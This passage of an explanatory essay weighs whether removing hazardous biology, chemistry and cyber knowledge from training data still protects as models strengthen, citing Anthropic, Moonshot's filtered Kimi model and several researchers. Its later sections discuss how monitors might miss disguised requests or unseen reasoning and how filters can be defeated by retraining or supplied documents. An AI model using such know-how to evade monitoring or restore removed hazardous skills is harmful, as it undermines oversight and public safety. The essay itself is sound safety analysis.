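Most people who have published a forecast expect removal to protect less once models can reason well and do their own research. They disagree about whether it will still be worth doing, and their answers depend heavily on whether they mean a model that a company runs privately or one that anyone can download.

### Anthropic's decision against filtering

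In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company hadn't adopted data filtering against chemical and biological weapons. He saw the appeal of filtering, which would also protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, its models lost little of the relevant ability, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the filters, but he expected that an effective one would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

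Wei also expects filtering to achieve even less as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on stored knowledge. Anthropic tried to address this with filtering too, but Wei said the result didn't give enough assurance.

Only this last point is a forecast about stronger models. The rest of Wei's case is that hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap, which is also true in weak models. The overlap becomes a bigger problem as models get stronger if the company has to keep every model below the same level of danger, because each new model would start further above that level and the filter would have to remove more.

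Anthropic's researchers had sounded more positive in August 2025, when Chen and colleagues reported their one-third reduction. The two accounts may not conflict, because a result like that can be promising as research but far too small to base a release decision on. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether later experiments went worse.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei had left out most of what people would need to judge the decision. He asked how elaborate the filter was, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work, whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and what had replaced the deleted documents. In his own work, replacing them with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If that also works in larger models, filtering may hinder science less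 than Wei fears.

Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, interpret the published results in a way that partly supports both men. Filters seem to give durable protection when they cover a whole field of science, but not when they target niche topics. They also cite a test in which filtering didn't work for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell whether such a failure comes from the method or from a weak filter.

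### A filtered model with trillions of parameters

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since published a comparison for a model close to the frontier. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that the company had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the announcement, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general programming skill. Moonshot puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, over 400 times the size of the models O'Brien trained.

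On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81% and a version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model kept about nine tenths of the other version's score, almost the same share as the strong pair in the invented table near the start. But it failed twice as often as the version without the measures (19% versus 9.5%).

We'd expect this if removal protects little in strong models, but a single pair can't show a trend, and cybersecurity is an especially difficult subject to remove. It was also the least thoroughly removed of the three subjects in the GRAM model with 800 million parameters, which had no chance to reason. Knowledge of software flaws is also relatively easy to rebuild, because the model can read the code and test each attempt by running it. A similar filter might protect much better in a subject that depends on laboratory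 measurements.

Moonshot also said that the filtered model still beat its predecessor at hacking, so the filtering set the model's hacking ability back by less than one release. O'Brien considers the effect fairly weak and worries that people will remember the announcement and not the numbers.

### Useful reasoning and rebuilding

Some critics think removal is bound to fail in strong models, because a model rebuilds missing knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful. Suppose a developer removes everything about refrigerators. A user can still ask for a machine that keeps a box colder than the room, and a model that knows enough physics may work out how to build one. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove either the physics or the ability to reason about it.

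One critic who made this argument in 2025 conceded that language models might never manage such a reconstruction, because they had been poor at inventing things. The discoveries of 2026 make that limit very unlikely to hold in mathematics and computing.

The critics are probably right that a developer can't remove only the reasoning a model would use to rebuild the missing knowledge. But good reasoning may not be enough to rebuild it. The refrigerator needs a liquid that boils at a suitable temperature, and if the filter has removed the boiling points, someone may have to measure them. On this argument, better reasoning would steeply and possibly abruptly reduce protection for results that follow from retained knowledge, but reduce it much less for knowledge that rests on measurement and trial.

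### If monitoring works, why filter?

Another objection is that even if a filter removes everything about a subject, the model can still look it up. To prevent that, a developer has to train the model not to do so or monitor what it reads and writes. If those safeguards work well enough, the developer could apply them to an unfiltered model and wouldn't need the filter.

The objection holds only if those safeguards almost never fail. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of harmful requests. Of the requests that get through, an unfiltered model completes 90% and a filtered model with a search tool completes 40%. Overall, 4.5% of harmful requests succeed without the filter and 2% with it, so the filter prevents more than half of the successes that the monitor would allow. If a better filtered model completed 80% instead of 40%, the overall figure would be 4%, and the filter would hardly be worth the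 loss to science.

The calculation from these invented figures holds only if a request's chance of getting past the monitor is unrelated to whether the model can complete it. In practice, a person skilled enough to get a hazardous document past the monitor is probably also good at choosing documents, so the filter would add less protection than calculated.

The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their users can switch the monitor off. It also doesn't apply to a private model after someone has stolen its weights.

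### A possible reversal with scale

Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further, in one case by a factor of more than 7,000 in training compute, but they don't assume that the trend will continue. They suggest it could be "U-shaped", with filtered models falling further behind at first as models get larger, then catching up. A large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that the filter missed, or from a few examples in its prompt, which a search tool could supply. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

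Testing filtered models with and without documents would help distinguish the two causes. If missed passages caused the reversal, the models would start to catch up even without documents, and a more accurate training filter would delay the reversal. If supplied examples caused it, the models would succeed only with documents, and improving the filter wouldn't help.

Even without a reversal, the performance gap between a filtered model and its twin can shrink while the slowdown grows. In the invented pair from earlier, the filtered model's loss starts 0.20 above its twin's. With a trillion times more compute, the slowdown would rise from 38 to about 9,600, but the difference in loss would shrink to 0.15. A forecast based on the slowdown therefore doesn't show that the performance gap will keep widening.

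Casper and colleagues list several unknowns behind these forecasts. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filters. It is also unclear whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter correctly passes as harmless, how much such text it would take, and how that amount changes with scale.

The last possibility is worth taking seriously because language models can sometimes combine facts scattered across their training data. For example, a model that has read only the distances from an unnamed city to several others might infer that the city is Paris. If models can piece together hazardous knowledge in the same way, they could acquire it even when a filter removes every document that states it.

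### Watching a model reason

Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful after a reversal. An unfiltered model might answer a hazardous question from memory in one line, but a filtered model would have to reason about the subject at length. A monitor would then have much more text to examine, so a user would find it harder to disguise the request.

If a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting each step, it misses a one-step answer 90% of the time but misses all of a 20-step derivation only 12% of the time. This assumes that each detection is independent. A monitor that fails to recognise the subject may miss all 20 steps, and filtering could make that more likely, because a model that never learned a subject's usual vocabulary would describe it in unfamiliar words. For example, it might describe a refrigerator only as a machine for keeping a box cold.

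A monitor also can't see reasoning unless the model writes it down, and models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model strong enough to rebuild missing knowledge may therefore be able to do much of the rebuilding unseen. Longer reasoning could still help with moderately capable models if a company runs them and can read what they write.

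### Users who aren't experts

A more modest case for removal is that most users aren't skilled at getting missing knowledge back. They would have to find suitable text for retraining, choose the right documents for the prompt, or recognise a correct derivation among wrong ones. In experiments, the researchers often pick the documents and already know the answers, so removal may protect better against ordinary users than it does in those experiments.

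That advantage shrinks as models take over the expert's part of the work, and O'Brien now thinks he underestimated how fast this would happen. *Deep Ignorance* argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool would add little, because its user could search without it. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was using a group of Claude agents that ran his experiments day and night, and he found them enormously helpful even though he already knew how to program. He wrote that he had based his earlier judgement too much on the chatbots of mid-2025.

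O'Brien still supports filtering, but he now stresses that it isn't enough for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filters to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks his paper should have emphasized ways to defeat filters more and the filters' success less.

Retraining may be a smaller obstacle than the number of training steps suggests. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether the difficulty of getting the right text would stop many people.

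### How long weaker models stay weak

A model whose weights are already public doesn't get better at reasoning by itself, although its users may give it better tools or train it further. But new models keep reaching the same level of skill more cheaply. Using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year.

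At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, the drop over 18 months would be about 47-fold.

Cheaper models also allow more attempts. If the price of an attempt fell 13-fold in a year, the money that buys 3,000 independent attempts today would buy 39,000 a year from now. The success rate per attempt needed for a 95% chance of recovering a removed algorithm at least once would fall from about one in 1,000 to about one in 13,000. But if someone has to test each result in a laboratory, running the model may be a small part of the total cost.

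Open-weight models are also close behind the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best private models reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average of about four months, based on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

The lag in cybersecurity seems longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. UK AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two other models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

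Based on these figures, a safeguard that works only on models below some fixed level of strength would not be useful on new models for long. If removal stopped working at the level the best private models have just reached, it would keep working on new open-weight models for perhaps three months longer, or a little over half a year in cybersecurity. Next year's weaker models will probably be stronger than today's best, even though they will still be behind the frontier.

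### Buying time

Removal could keep working as models improve for knowledge that a model can't derive and that is hard to find in any document. However, filters mostly delete text that developers collected from the public web, where a model with a search tool can still find it. For most hazardous subjects, removal from a strong model therefore probably delays the danger at best.

How long removal protects also depends on other developers, because an attacker can choose whichever model works best. Raschka places Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, 84 days further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If one developer perfectly filtered a model at Kimi's level and a rival released an unfiltered one at Ergo's level, the rival would catch up in about 84 days at the frontier's recent pace, and the filter would then protect hardly anyone.

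Moonshot's stated aim is consistent with buying time. The company says it tries not to release open weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. It can meet that aim by keeping each model below the existing limit, even if each release is more dangerous than the last.

The forecasts lead to different recommendations for private and open-weight models. Wei argues against filtering biology and chemistry out of Anthropic's own models, weak or strong. He prefers classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, because the company can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. He doesn't rule out filtering subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

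O'Brien, like Rathi and Radford, suggests that a company could give the public a filtered version of a private model and give approved specialists a version with the full knowledge. O'Brien thinks over 99% of users would need only the filtered version. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train the removed subject back in fairly efficiently, without starting from scratch, but that an attacker would still find this expensive. Both proposals would also apply to strong models, as one safeguard among several.

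For open-weight models, a developer has few alternatives to removal, so the expectation that removal will protect less as models improve isn't a reason to limit it to weak models. O'Brien concludes that developers should immediately put much more work into models that resist both retraining on hazardous text and reasoning about it when a user supplies it. Nobody can recall the copies once a model is released, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, so a developer also has to consider what tools and documents people will be able to combine with the model years later.
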